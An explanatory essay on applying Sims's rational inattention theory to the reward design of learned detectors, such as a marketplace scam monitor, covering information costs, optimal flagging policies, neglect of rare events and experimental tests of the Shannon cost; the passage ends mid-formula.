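# Rational inattention as a reward design principle: trading detection accuracy against processing cost in learned monitors

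## What does it mean to charge a monitor for attention?

Rational inattention is an economic theory about how decision makers choose what to learn. Christopher Sims, an American macroeconomist, proposed it to explain why people leave so much freely available information unused. The theory values a decision by its payoff minus a penalty for the information that went into it. An engineer can add the same penalty to the score used to train a machine, so that the machine also loses points for the attention it uses.

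A monitor, here, is a system that examines items and decides which to flag as harmful, false or faulty. Picture one that watches the messages on an online marketplace, where some of the senders are running scams. A thousand messages arrive every minute. For any single message the monitor could read the whole conversation, look up the sender's old accounts and follow every link, but it can't do that a thousand times a minute. Most messages will get a glance, and something has to settle what the glance is for. (The items could just as well be bank payments, or the actions of an AI agent.)

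Suppose 100 of the thousand messages are scams, and the monitor flags 80 of them along with 45 of the 900 harmless messages. The base rate, the share of all items that are bad, is 10%. The monitor's recall, the share of bad items it flags, is 80%, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items it flags, is 5%. Neither of these two rates means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. A flag raises the probability that a message is a scam from 10% to 64%, because 80 of the 125 flagged messages are scams. A pass lowers it to about 2.3%, because 20 of the 875 passed messages are scams. These revised probabilities are called posteriors.

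The monitor's policy is the rule that turns a message into a verdict. Policies are usually random, so a policy might flag a given message with probability 0.7 and pass it with probability 0.3. Training adjusts the policy to raise a score, called the reward, or to lower a penalty, called the loss, which is often the reward with its sign reversed. If the marketplace gives 5 points for each scam caught and takes away 1 for each false alarm, this monitor earns 80 × 5 − 45 = 355 points per thousand messages. To add a charge for attention to this reward, the designer needs a measure of how much the monitor learned.

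### Measuring what the monitor learned

The usual measure comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, in which more surprising outcomes carry more information. Stone (2018), in *Information Theory*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Heads carries $\log_2(1/0.9) = 0.15$ bits and tails carries $\log_2(1/0.1) = 3.32$ bits. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.469 bits, which is the coin's entropy. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. For the monitor, each message is like the 90/10 coin, so 0.469 bits is its uncertainty about whether a message is a scam before looking, and the most it could learn on average by looking.

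Entropy describes one state of belief. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance between two, for instance belief before and after a flag. For a new distribution $p$ and an old one $q$ it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The flag raised the probability of a scam from 10% to 64%, which gives $0.64\log_2(0.64/0.1) + 0.36\log_2(0.36/0.9) = 1.24$ bits. A pass lowered it to 2.3%, which gives only 0.067 bits. "Distance" is a loose word for this because the order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them reduces the first figure from 1.24 to 0.92 bits.

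Mutual information is the average of these moves. One message in eight gets a flag, so the verdict conveys 0.125 × 1.24 + 0.875 × 0.067, about 0.21 bits per message. Entropy gives the same answer by another route. Uncertainty about a message starts at 0.469 bits and averages 0.255 bits once the verdict is in, and the difference is again 0.21. If the monitor flagged messages by rolling dice, the posteriors would equal the base rate and the mutual information would be zero. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

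A yes-or-no verdict can convey at most one bit of information, and this one conveys about a fifth of a bit. Stone warns against confusing a bit, which is an amount of information, with a binary digit, and compares the mistake to confusing a pint of milk with a pint bottle.

How much information a verdict carries also depends on what the information is about. The 0.21 bits are about whether the message is a scam, but the monitor examines the whole message. If its policy always gives the same text the same verdict, the text determines the verdict, so the verdict carries its full entropy as information about the text, which is 0.54 bits for a flag raised on 12.5% of messages. The extra 0.33 bits are about what distinguishes the scams it caught from those it missed, and the false alarms from the other harmless messages. An information cost is a charge on how much the decision reveals about what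 the monitor examined, so a designer has to specify which of these quantities the charge covers. The examples below use the simpler one, information about whether the message is a scam.

### From scarce attention to limited channels

Herbert Simon described the cost of attention before there was mathematics for charging for it, in a 1971 essay on organizations that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Just as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, he argued, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information falls on whoever receives it, so a new computer or department relieves the rest of an organization only if it takes in more information than it puts out. The marketplace monitor passes this test if it reads a thousand messages and hands 125 to a human reviewer, but it would fail if it attached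 a page of commentary to every message.

Sims made the scarcity that Simon's essay described measurable in units of information. He wanted to explain why prices and spending respond slowly and smoothly to economic news. Economists could reproduce this only by adding several kinds of friction to their models, such as a cost of changing a price or a delay in hearing the news. In 1998, and then with worked solutions in 2003, Sims proposed a single friction in their place. He treated a person as a communication channel, like a telephone line, with a limited capacity, which is the most information its output can carry about its input. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, showed that when actions can depend on observations only through such a channel, the effect resembles that of the older frictions. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, listed the need for far fewer free parameters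 as one of the idea's attractions.

Economists already had models of costly information before Sims. Hansen (2026) explains in *Hansen’s Reflection in Memoriam of Christopher A. Sims* that earlier work usually took signals, meaning whatever evidence reaches the decision maker, as given, while Sims made them a choice. *Rational Inattention*, a survey of the field by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), gives examples of how restrictive the older assumptions were. In one common setup, an agent either pays a fixed fee and learns everything or pays nothing and learns nothing. In Peter Diamond's 1971 model of shopping, buyers discover prices one store at a time and, surprisingly, every store charges the monopoly price. If buyers can instead compare several stores at once, imperfectly, that result disappears, and markups stay positive but rise and fall with the cost of information.

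In the rational inattention model, the agent may choose a signal of any form, at a cost. Under the older pattern, a marketplace monitor would either open a message and learn the truth or leave it closed. A flexible monitor can check each message only for mentions of payment outside the site, or read closely when the sums are large and barely at all otherwise. This flexibility is an idealization. Maćkowiak and colleagues borrow a counterexample from Sims in which a prospector who wants to know whether there is oil underground has to drill a test well, because no cheaper, vaguer signal is available.

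### The general problem

Let $x$ be the state of the world (scam or harmless) and $y$ the action (flag or pass). The agent starts with a prior belief about $x$, which for the monitor is the base rate. It picks a signal, pays for it, updates its belief and acts. Written out like that, there are two things to choose, the signal and what to do with it. They collapse into one. If two different signals would lead to the same action, the agent has paid for a distinction it never uses. Woodford (2008), in *Inattention as a Source of Randomized Discrete Adjustment*, proves this for a firm deciding whether to review its prices, a yes-or-no decision much like flagging. The best signal for the firm contains a recommendation to review or not to review, and nothing else. So it is enough to choose the policy $f(y\mid x)$, the probability of each action in each state:

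$$\max_f \; \mathbb{E}[U(y,x)] - \lambda\, I(y;x).$$

$U$ is the payoff (5, −1 or 0 points in the example), and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over messages and verdicts. $I$ is mutual information, the standard but disputed measure of processing cost. The attention price $\lambda$ converts bits into points so that this cost can be subtracted from the payoff. The optimal policy generally makes random mistakes, but fewer where more is at stake.

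Comparing three fixed policies shows the effect of charging for attention. The first row is the monitor from the opening example. The second reads messages more closely and reaches 95% recall with a 1% false-alarm rate. The third passes every message without reading it. All figures are per thousand messages.

| Monitor | Points before the charge | Bits | Net at λ = 0.5 | Net at λ = 1 | Net at λ = 2 |
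|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick (80% recall, 5% false alarms) | 355 | 214 | 248 | 141 | −72 |
| Careful (95% recall, 1% false alarms) | 466 | 380 | 276 | 86 | −294 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When $\lambda$ is half a point per bit, the careful monitor scores highest. At one point per bit, the quick monitor scores highest, because the careful monitor's extra accuracy gains fewer points than the penalty for its extra processing takes away. At two points per bit (the last column), the monitor that never looks scores highest of the three. A designer who sets $\lambda$ too high will therefore get a monitor that maximizes its reward by not monitoring.

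### A price or a limit

Sims's 2003 paper set a fixed limit on mutual information and let the agent do the best it could within that limit. Most later work instead penalizes each unit of information. Woodford points out that in a one-off problem, both approaches produce the same set of efficient policies. Each limit corresponds to exactly one penalty rate, and tighter limits correspond to higher rates. The rate implied by a limit is the value of one more unit of capacity.

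A cap on information and a price per bit can lead to different policies when the stakes change. Under a cap of 300 bits per thousand messages, the marketplace monitor can't use the careful policy, however much the scams harm their victims. If it is instead charged one point per bit, and the stakes double to 10 points per scam and 2 per false alarm, the careful monitor now nets 552 points and the quick one 496, so the better policy is the one that uses more information. This is roughly Woodford's reason for preferring a price. A manager has far more attention than any single task receives and could give this task more if it mattered enough, but would then have to neglect something else.

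A ceiling on information fits better than a constant price per bit when several tasks draw on one fixed supply of attention. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite work by Mondria and Quintana-Domeque on financial contagion, in which investors with a fixed limit on information shift their attention from a healthy market to one in distress, which hurts the healthy market. With a constant price per bit, the two markets would not be linked in this way. Similarly, if a monitor had two message queues, a burst of scams in one would reduce its attention to the other under a shared ceiling but not under a constant price. Some cases fall in between, since fatigue can make each further bit cost more than the last.

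### Describing people and designing machines

Economists mostly use the theory to describe how inattentive people behave, with the cost term standing for a limit those people already have. Maćkowiak and colleagues call it an "as-if" model, best suited to decisions that people repeat many times. This is their reply to the objection that someone too limited to read everything is unlikely to solve an optimization problem about what to read. A personnel manager who goes through hundreds of CVs a day has learned which lines to look at. A driver has had no such practice when a tire bursts on a nearby car, so the theory probably describes that driver badly.

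A designer uses the same formula for a different purpose. The machine may have no relevant limit until someone writes a processing penalty into its reward, and the designer chooses $\lambda$, which an economist would try to estimate from behavior. Data about people can't refute such a reward. It succeeds if the trained monitor serves the designer's purposes better than one trained without the penalty. The objection about optimization is also weaker here, because a monitor makes the same kind of decision millions of times and training searches for good policies, although it may not find the best one.

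The plainest reason to charge a monitor for attention is that processing costs money, but the bill is usually for computation (operations, tokens, time), which mutual information doesn't measure. Sims drew a similar distinction. If the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, a clinical trial of a new drug yields one bit, and so does stepping outside to see whether it is raining, though the trial takes far more work. A neural network that runs every message through the same layers does the same work whether its verdict conveys half a bit or none. Bits can be the real expense when a sensor sends its readings over a narrow link, and Sims counted such "wiring" among the costs that bits measure reasonably well. Elsewhere, a designer worried about the bill may do better to charge a computation cost, which prices the resources directly.

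The other reasons to penalize attention apply even when processing is free. A policy that uses little information about each message reacts to few of its features, so people may find it easier to understand and check. It may also generalize better to messages it never saw in training, because a monitor that can carry only a fraction of a bit from each example has less room to memorize accidents of the training set. Some designers also want a simulated human reviewer to get tired and skip lines as a real one does, and penalizing attention is one way to make it miss things.

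## What does an optimal inattentive detector do?

The three marketplace monitors were fixed examples, and none was the best response to a penalty on information. When a detector can only flag or pass, the theory gives the best policy exactly. Passing a bad item (a miss) loses $M$ points, flagging a harmless one (a false alarm) loses $F$, and a correct verdict loses nothing. In the marketplace, $M = 5$, since a missed scam forfeits the 5 points for catching it, and $F = 1$. The formulas are simpler in nats, so $\lambda$ is now the penalty per nat, and one point per bit becomes about 1.44 points per nat.

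### How the price sets the flagging probabilities

Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall, $a$ for the false-alarm rate and $q$ for the share of all items that the detector flags, so that $q = \pi r + (1-\pi)a$. Suppose the detector catches slightly more of the bad items. Each extra catch saves $M$, but it also makes the verdict more informative. Differentiating the mutual information gives the extra nats per catch:

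$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Each term is a log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a flag divided by the chance of a pass. The extra information is the gap between how readily the detector flags bad items and how readily it flags items in general. At the optimum, one more catch costs exactly as much in information as it saves, so $\lambda$ times this gap equals $M$. For harmless items the trade runs the other way. An extra false alarm costs $F$ but makes the verdict less informative, which saves on the charge. Together:

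$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{M}{\lambda}, \qquad \ln\frac{a}{1-a} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \frac{F}{\lambda}.$$

Both probabilities are logistic (S-shaped) functions of the payoff divided by $\lambda$. Their shared term shifts both toward passing if the detector flags few items overall, and toward flagging if it flags many.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), proved the general version for any finite number of actions:

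$$P(i\mid x) = \frac{P_i\,e^{U(i,x)/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j\,e^{U(j,x)/\lambda}},$$

where $P_i$ is how often the agent takes action $i$ overall. If the actions look interchangeable before the agent learns anything, the weights $P_i$ are equal and cancel. What remains is the multinomial logit, perhaps the most common model of choice in economics. Its usual derivation adds noise of one particular shape to people's valuations, and Matějka and McKay point out that nobody has a clear economic or psychological reason for that shape. In their derivation the randomness comes from the price of information.

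The weights matter a lot for detectors because bad items are usually rare. Suppose the bad items are rarer and worse than marketplace scams, with one item in 1,000 bad, $M = 100$, $F = 1$ and $\lambda = 20$. The logistic formula without the weights would flag 99.3% of the bad items and 48.8% of the harmless ones. The optimal detector flags only 1.37% of all items, which is a log-odds of −4.27. For a bad item, the payoff adds 100/20 = 5 to the log-odds, giving 0.73, or a 67% chance of a flag. For a harmless item, it subtracts 1/20 = 0.05, giving −4.32, or a 1.3% chance.

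Only the ratio of payoffs to $\lambda$ enters these formulas. Doubling both $M$ and $F$ therefore has the same effect on behavior as halving $\lambda$. In this example, either change would raise recall from 67% to 99.6%.

### Random errors in chosen amounts

This detector misses a third of the bad items, and nothing about those items explains why it missed them and caught the others. These random misses are part of the optimum. As recall approaches 100%, its log-odds grow without limit, and so does the number of nats needed to catch one more bad item. The optimal detector therefore still misses some bad items at any finite $M$. The costs determine how many errors of each kind it makes, but the errors fall on items at random because a coin flip requires no information about the item.

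In the marketplace example, a verdict fixed by a message's text carried 0.33 bits that had no bearing on whether the message was a scam and so earned no points. If the text determines whether a message is a scam, a detector penalized for using information about the text scores highest by randomizing, which also removes those extra bits.

When the stakes differ across items, errors are most common where they do the least harm. Maćkowiak and colleagues illustrate this with an employer who can hire an applicant of unknown quality or take a known fallback. The employer rarely turns away a brilliant applicant or hires a terrible one, and errs mostly on people who are about as good as the fallback. A detector behaves similarly if some bad items do more harm than others. Suppose the bad items in the $\lambda = 20$ example include a few with unusual miss costs, too few to change the overall flagging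 rate. The detector would catch 99.7% of those with a miss cost of 200 and about 15% of those with a miss cost of 50.

### Two posteriors

The logistic equations also fix what a verdict means. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged item is bad is $\pi r/q$, and the probability that a passed item is bad is $\pi(1-r)/(1-q)$. Call these posteriors $p_F$ and $p_P$. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of flagging a bad item over the odds of flagging any item, which the first logistic equation sets at $e^{M/\lambda}$. The second equation does the same for harmless items:

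$$\frac{p_F}{p_P} = e^{M/\lambda}, \qquad \frac{1-p_F}{1-p_P} = e^{-F/\lambda}.$$

With two equations and two unknowns, the solution is

$$p_P = \frac{e^{F/\lambda}-1}{e^{(M+F)/\lambda}-1}, \qquad p_F = e^{M/\lambda}\,p_P.$$

In *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, Caplin and Dean (2013) derived the general form of these ratios by treating the posteriors as the choice variables.

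In the marketplace example, a charge of one point per bit gives $p_P = 1/63$ and $p_F = 32/63$. The optimal monitor passes a message when the chance of a scam has fallen to 1.6% and flags it when the chance has reached about 50%. Its recall is 87% and its false-alarm rate is 9.3%. After the charge for information, it nets 149.5 points per thousand messages. The quick monitor nets 141, so it was evidently close to optimal.

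The base rate appears nowhere in the two formulas. It affects only how often each verdict occurs. The posteriors, weighted by how often the detector reaches them, have to average out to the base rate, so

$$q = \frac{\pi - p_P}{p_F - p_P}.$$

In the $\lambda = 20$ example, $p_P$ is 0.033% and $p_F$ is 4.9%. If the base rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the optimal detector flags 3.4% of items instead of 1.4%, and its recall rises from 67% to 84%, but a flagged item is still 4.9% likely to be bad. For a detector with fixed recall and a fixed false-alarm rate, the same doubling would raise the probability that a flagged item is bad from 4.9% to 9.4%.

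A graph from *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2017) shows why the optimal posteriors stay the same when the base rate moves a little. The horizontal axis is the probability that an item is bad. Each verdict has a curve showing its expected payoff at that probability, minus the cost of being that certain. Both curves bend downward. A policy that leads to two posteriors corresponds to a straight line from a point on the pass curve to a point on the flag curve, and its value (up to a constant) is the height of the line at the base rate. The best line rests on top of both curves and touches each once. The touching points are the posteriors, and the same line remains the highest for any base rate between them.

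### Where the detector stops looking

If the base rate is below $p_P$, both posteriors are higher, so no mixture of them can average out to it, and the detector passes everything unexamined. If the base rate is above $p_F$, the detector flags everything unexamined. At $\lambda = 20$ in the running example, it examines items only when the base rate is between 0.033% and 4.9%, so at a base rate of 5% it would flag every item without examining any.

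Caplin and Dean give a condition for an action that the agent never takes, and here it provides a direct test. A detector that passes everything is optimal if

$$\pi\, e^{M/\lambda} + (1-\pi)\, e^{-F/\lambda} \le 1.$$

When one item in 1,000 is bad, looking is worthwhile at $\lambda = 20$, where the left side is 1.10, but not at $\lambda = 28$, where it is 0.9995.

As $\lambda$ rises, the two limits converge on $F/(M+F)$, which is 1 in 101 here. At that base rate, flagging everything has the same expected loss as passing everything. This is the last base rate at which information is still worth acquiring, because neither verdict is better without it.

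In the marketplace, where the base rate is 10%, the optimal monitor stops inspecting messages when the processing penalty reaches about 3.75 points per bit. At 2 points per bit, passing everything was the best of the three fixed policies, but the optimal monitor still inspects messages and nets 36 points per thousand.

People show some of this behavior in the laboratory. *Rational Inattention Lecture 5* (Dean, 2022) describes an experiment in which 54 subjects saw a screen of 100 balls and had to judge whether 49 or 51 were red. Their answers when the two counts were equally likely revealed the posterior at which each subject was willing to act. Dean then raised the prior probability of one answer to 60%, 75% and 85%. Subjects whose threshold was below the new prior should have stopped looking and always given the likely answer, and 33%, 46% and 41% of them always gave it. Among the others,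 who should have kept looking, only 3%, 10% and 14% always gave the likely answer. The differences between the groups are in the direction the theory predicts, but smaller than the predicted 100% versus 0%.

The range of neglect also depends on which actions are available. Suppose a detector handles messages that users have already reported, nearly all of them scams, and can either send a message to a human or release it. It may send everything to the human unexamined. Now add the option of deleting the sender's account, which gains a lot if the message is a scam and loses a lot if it isn't. The messages are now worth examining, and the detector can release those it has evidence are harmless. Adding the option to delete has made release more common. Matějka and McKay prove that this kind of effect can happen under rational inattention but never under the standard logit. Dean reports a test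 of the same structure with 28 subjects, in which adding a risky third option raised the share who picked an existing option, when that option was best, from 28% to 56%.

### One bad item in a thousand

The table shows the running example ($M = 100$, $F = 1$, base rate 1 in 1,000) as the price of information rises. The last column gives the combined cost of misses and false alarms, excluding the charge for information.

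| λ (per nat) | Recall | False-alarm rate | Chance a flagged item is bad | Chance a passed item is bad | Error cost per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | almost 100% | 0.45% | 18% | 1 in 2.7 billion | 4.5 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.95% | 9.5% | 1 in 231,000 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 92% | 1.3% | 6.5% | 1 in 12,200 | 21.4 |
| 20 | 67% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 1 in 3,020 | 45.7 |
| 25 | 27% | 0.66% | 4.0% | 1 in 1,370 | 79.2 |
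| 27 | 8.5% | 0.22% | 3.7% | 1 in 1,090 | 93.7 |
| 28 | 0 | 0 | no flags | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |

Doubling the price from 5 to 10 lowers recall by less than half a percentage point, because the penalty for a miss is so large that the detector uses less information by flagging more loosely instead. As the price rises further, recall starts to fall. An increase of about 40%, from 20 to 27.9, takes recall from 67% to zero, where it stays at every higher price. Recall falls continuously but steeply, so a designer who tested only prices of 10 and 30 would miss the decline from a nearly perfect detector to a useless one.

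As the price rises from 20 to 27, recall falls by seven-eighths, but the chance that a flagged item is bad falls only from 4.9% to 3.7%. Someone who audits only flagged items could easily miss the drop in recall.

The reward is also a weak warning sign. At $\lambda = 25$ the optimal detector still catches 27% of the bad items, but after the information penalty its reward is only 1.1 units per thousand items higher than that of a detector that never looks. For comparison, a detector that flags nothing loses 100 units per thousand items to misses. With so little to gain, a training run could plausibly settle on never looking even at values of $\lambda$ where looking is still optimal.

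### Preparing for rare events

In the table, the detector fails to notice a rare event. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) studies people who fail to work out in advance what to do about one. In its model, an agent plans one action for normal times and another for the rare event. The agent is unsure which action is right in either case, and losses grow with the square of the error. The agent has a fixed number of bits to divide between thinking about the two cases.

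The best split of bits between cases depends on the product of each case's probability, the harm from a mistake in it, and the initial uncertainty about what to do. If the rare event is a thousandth as likely as normal times and the cases are otherwise alike, the event gets about half a bit out of 6 and none out of 4. If mistakes in the rare event are also a thousand times as harmful, the bits divide equally.

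So higher stakes can offset rarity, but they don't produce equal performance. As long as both cases get some attention, the agent equalizes probability times expected loss. An event a thousandth as likely as another then brings an expected loss a thousand times as large when it happens. This ratio holds however harmful mistakes are, because the agent gives more harmful mistakes just enough extra thought to restore it. Good decisions in normal times are therefore poor evidence of readiness for unusual ones. Knowing the right action in one case also helps little in the other unless the two actions are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, perfect knowledge of one removes only a quarter of the variance in the other.

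Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's most vivid example is the Fukushima nuclear accident. After the tsunami cut the power, staff had to vent a reactor but found that the emergency manual didn't explain how to do so without electricity. The model offers an explanation for why those instructions were never written. But Maćkowiak and Wiederholt chose Fukushima, like the financial crises they also discuss, because people had been unprepared, so the example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

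They add that limited liability makes the neglect worse. An agent whose losses are capped gains less from avoiding the largest errors, which come in the case the agent has thought about least. *Lack of Preparation for Rare Events* (2018), the published version, keeps this result. A detector's designer can create the same problem by capping the penalty for any single error in training. In the running example at $\lambda = 20$, capping the miss cost at 50 would make the detector pass everything at any base rate below 0.43%, which includes the actual base rate of 0.1%.

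Experience can also mislead. In an extension of the model, agents estimate the event's probability from what they have seen. If they start at 1%, with as much confidence as 100 observations would give, then a hundred quiet periods halve the estimate, and a single event brings it back to about 1%. Attention fades and returns with it. A detector may not recover so easily. If its estimate of the base rate comes only from its own flags, then once the estimate falls below the stopping point it finds no more bad items, and no evidence arrives to correct it. (The base rate may also respond to the monitor, since scammers can notice that nobody is looking.)

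A detector needs a much smaller increase in stakes than a planner does to offset rarity. For the planner, an event ten times as rare requires mistakes to be ten times as harmful. For the detector, $p_P$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-M/\lambda}$, so adding about $2.3\lambda$ to the miss penalty $M$ is enough. At $\lambda = 20$, raising $M$ from 100 to 146 lowers the stopping point from 3.3 bad items in 10,000 to 3.3 in 100,000. The increase is small because watching for very rare events requires little mutual information. When one item in 1,000 is bad, the total uncertainty about an item is 0.011 bits, about a fortieth of the marketplace figure. If a system instead does the same work on every item, looking is worthwhile only when $\pi M$ exceeds the fixed penalty for that work, so an item ten times as rare has to be ten times as harmful.

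An event can also strongly affect the best action without being worth learning about. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) shows that responses to arbitrarily unlikely contingencies generally drive the best action in its setting. Yet an investor in that setting with a standard form of risk aversion would not give up even a small fraction of her returns to learn what mix of shocks was coming. Attention in these models depends on how valuable it is to change one's mind, so neglecting an event doesn't prove that the event is unimportant.

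### What depends on the Shannon cost

Some of these conclusions hold under almost any cost of information. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that random errors appear in every model with noisy signals, and that in most models with costly information, actions respond more to the facts when stakes are higher or information costs are lower. The rule of one posterior per verdict requires only that the agent can choose any signal and that more informative signals cost more.

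Caplin and colleagues show that the two posteriors don't move with small changes in the base rate whenever the cost is the average of some fixed convex function of the posterior, minus that function's value at the prior. Shannon's measure is one such cost, but the values of $p_P$ and $p_F$ derived above, the logistic formula and every number in the table are specific to it. So is Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's exact thousandfold ratio, although rarer events would still get less thought under other reasonable costs.

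Whether there is a range where the detector passes everything depends on the cost function. The Shannon cost always produces one, because the marginal cost of certainty is infinite and so $p_P$ is never zero. A flat cost per item also produces one. But Caplin and Dean describe alternative costs under which an agent may choose to become completely certain. With one of those and a high enough $M$, a pass could mean that the item is definitely harmless. The lower limit would then be zero, and the detector would keep inspecting items however rare the bad ones became.

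Within the family of costs that Caplin and colleagues study, only the Shannon cost implies that an optimal detector is equally likely to flag any two items with the same payoffs. Under it, a clumsy scam and a well-disguised one that would do equal harm get the same recall, as if they were equally easy to recognize.

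## Is mutual information the right measure of processing cost?

Using mutual information as the cost implies equal recall for clumsy scams and well-disguised ones, which is hard to believe of people or of most machines. Economists have tested that cost on human subjects, most of whom don't behave as it predicts. A designer doesn't need to imitate people, but the ways people depart from the prediction show what mutual information leaves out, including the extra work of detecting a well-disguised scam.

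### Why economists use it

According to *Modeling information acquisition* (2025), most papers assume a mutual information cost largely because it is tractable. Behavior then takes the familiar logit form, and a basic optimality condition solves the problem.

Shannon's coding theorems give a better reason, because they tie mutual information to the length of real transmissions. Suppose a sensor has already identified which marketplace messages are scams and must send its verdicts over a narrow link, and the designer will accept the quick monitor's 80% recall and 5% false alarm rate. The sensor then needs at least about 214 binary digits per thousand messages, which equals the mutual information, and it can approach that minimum only by encoding long runs of messages together. Sending one digit per verdict takes a thousand. The theorems cover only the transmission of verdicts, not the effort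 of working out which messages are scams.

Mutual information can also be defended with axioms. It seems reasonable that learning something in two steps should cost the same in total as learning it in one. Mutual information has this property, but so does a large family of other costs. Caplin, Dean and Leahy single out mutual information from that family by adding another axiom, invariance under compression, under which splitting or merging states that have the same payoffs must not change behavior. This axiom gives the two scams equal recall, so anyone who finds that result implausible has a reason to doubt the axiom.

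### Guessing colors for money

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed 52 student subjects screens of 100 balls, of which either 49 or 51 were red, with equal probability. With no time limit, anyone willing to count could be right every time. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 "probability points", each worth a 1% chance of a \$40 prize, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Paying in chances keeps the payoff proportional to the points even for people who dislike risk. Each subject answered 50 questions at each reward, but only one of the 200 counted for payment, so a correct answer was worth on average about one cent at the lowest reward and 19 cents at the highest.

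With two equally likely states and a reward of $r$ for a correct answer, the logistic formula for accuracy $P$ reduces to

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{r}{\lambda}.$$

The accuracy at one reward therefore determines $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ determines the accuracy at every other reward. The table shows this calculation for the pooled answers, using figures that Caplin, Martin and colleagues computed from the same data (*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, 2026).

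| Reward (points) | Actual accuracy | Accuracy predicted from the 5-point row | λ implied by this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | (used for the fit) | 7 |
| 40 | 71% | 99.6% | 44 |
| 70 | 72% | 99.99% | 74 |
| 95 | 75% | over 99.99% | 85 |

The subjects responded to money, but far too weakly to fit the model. Fitting $\lambda$ at the top reward instead doesn't help, because the model then predicts 51% accuracy at 5 points, barely better than guessing.

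Pooling subjects exaggerates the Shannon model's failure. Suppose half the subjects found counting almost effortless and the other half found it too hard to be worth doing. Each subject could obey the model, and the group would still score about 75% at every reward. So Dean and Neligh also tested each subject separately, using the accuracy at one reward to predict the accuracy at a higher one. Of the 48 subjects in this count, 21 improved significantly more slowly than predicted on at least one pair of rewards and never significantly faster. Four improved significantly faster on at least one pair and never significantly more slowly, two did both, and 21 showed no significant departure.

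Dean's lecture slides give a different split, with 44% of subjects too slow and 19% too fast when the 5-point accuracy predicts the 95-point accuracy. The 44% agrees with 21 out of 48, but the 19% is hard to reconcile with the draft, where only six subjects, or 13%, were too fast on any pair, including the 5-to-95 comparison. The two figures must come from different tests or different samples. It still seems safe to conclude that slow responders outnumber fast ones, but not that 19% of subjects were too fast. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023), the published version, still concludes that the results are qualitatively inconsistent with a cost linear in Shannon entropy.

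Accuracy also responds weakly to reward in other tasks. In one, 55 subjects judged whether three or four of seven equations were correct, and accuracy rose from 83% when the reward was 5 points to 84% when it was 95. *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics* (Caplin, Csaba and colleagues, 2018) reports another, in which online workers decided whether 24 polygons included more heptagons or nonagons. Multiplying the reward by 32 raised accuracy from 63% to 68%.

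Under Sims's original fixed limit on information, accuracy in these tasks wouldn't depend on the reward at all. The small changes observed are closer to that prediction than to what a constant cost per bit predicts. But Caplin, Martin and colleagues rejected the fixed limit for the red balls, the polygons and a dot-counting task. They couldn't reject it for the equations, where accuracy was already high, or for a task of judging angles by eye. Extra effort probably doesn't improve accuracy much in the angle task, since there is nothing to count.

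None of this refutes rational inattention in general. In the red-ball experiment, 81% of subjects showed no significant violation of the conditions for having some information cost, but that cost wasn't mutual information.

Dean and Neligh tested compression directly with another 23 subjects. The number of red balls now varied over a range, from 47–54 in the narrowest version to 41–60 in the widest, and subjects had only to say whether it was above 50. All counts on the same side of 50 have the same payoffs, so the Shannon cost implies equal accuracy at 51 and at 60. But accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball of distance from the middle, an effect called perceptual distance. In the marketplace, this would mean that disguised scams get through more often than clumsy ones.

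### One person's cost at a time

Dewan and Neligh (2020), in *Estimating information cost functions in models of rational inattention*, tried to find each person's cost function instead of testing a single candidate. Their 81 subjects saw between 38 and 42 dots and had to say exactly how many, once at each reward from 1 to 100 points. With so many reward levels, the data trace out a curve of accuracy against reward for every subject, and different costs imply different curves. Having five possible answers helps too, because some costs that look alike when there are two answers come apart when there are five. For mutual information the curve is logistic,

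$$P = \frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{4 + e^{r/\lambda}},$$

which starts at the 20% that pure guessing gives. If more information instead requires a fixed fee, the curve is a step. Someone who gets 30% right at a glance, and can reach 80% by spending effort worth 30 points, should make the effort only when the reward exceeds 30/(0.8 − 0.3) = 60.

More than 85% of the subjects behaved consistently with some information cost, but only a little over half responded to the reward. Among those who did, about two-thirds fit best with either mutual information or Tsallis entropy, a generalization with an extra parameter for the shape of the curve. About a quarter fit best with the fixed fee, and about a seventh with a model in which the cost rises with the precision of a normally distributed signal. Because Tsallis entropy allows shapes that mutual information doesn't, including curves that reach perfect accuracy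 at a finite reward, the two-thirds figure isn't evidence for mutual information specifically. The fixed-fee result may be more interesting for a monitor, since some people apparently behave as in older economic models, where an agent either looks properly or doesn't look at all.

### Costs that repair particular faults

The weak response to rewards calls for a cost that climbs more steeply as accuracy improves. Posterior-separable costs, under which the posteriors don't move with small changes in the base rate, allow this. They have the form

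$$K = \kappa\,\big(\mathbb{E}[T(p)] - T(\pi)\big),$$

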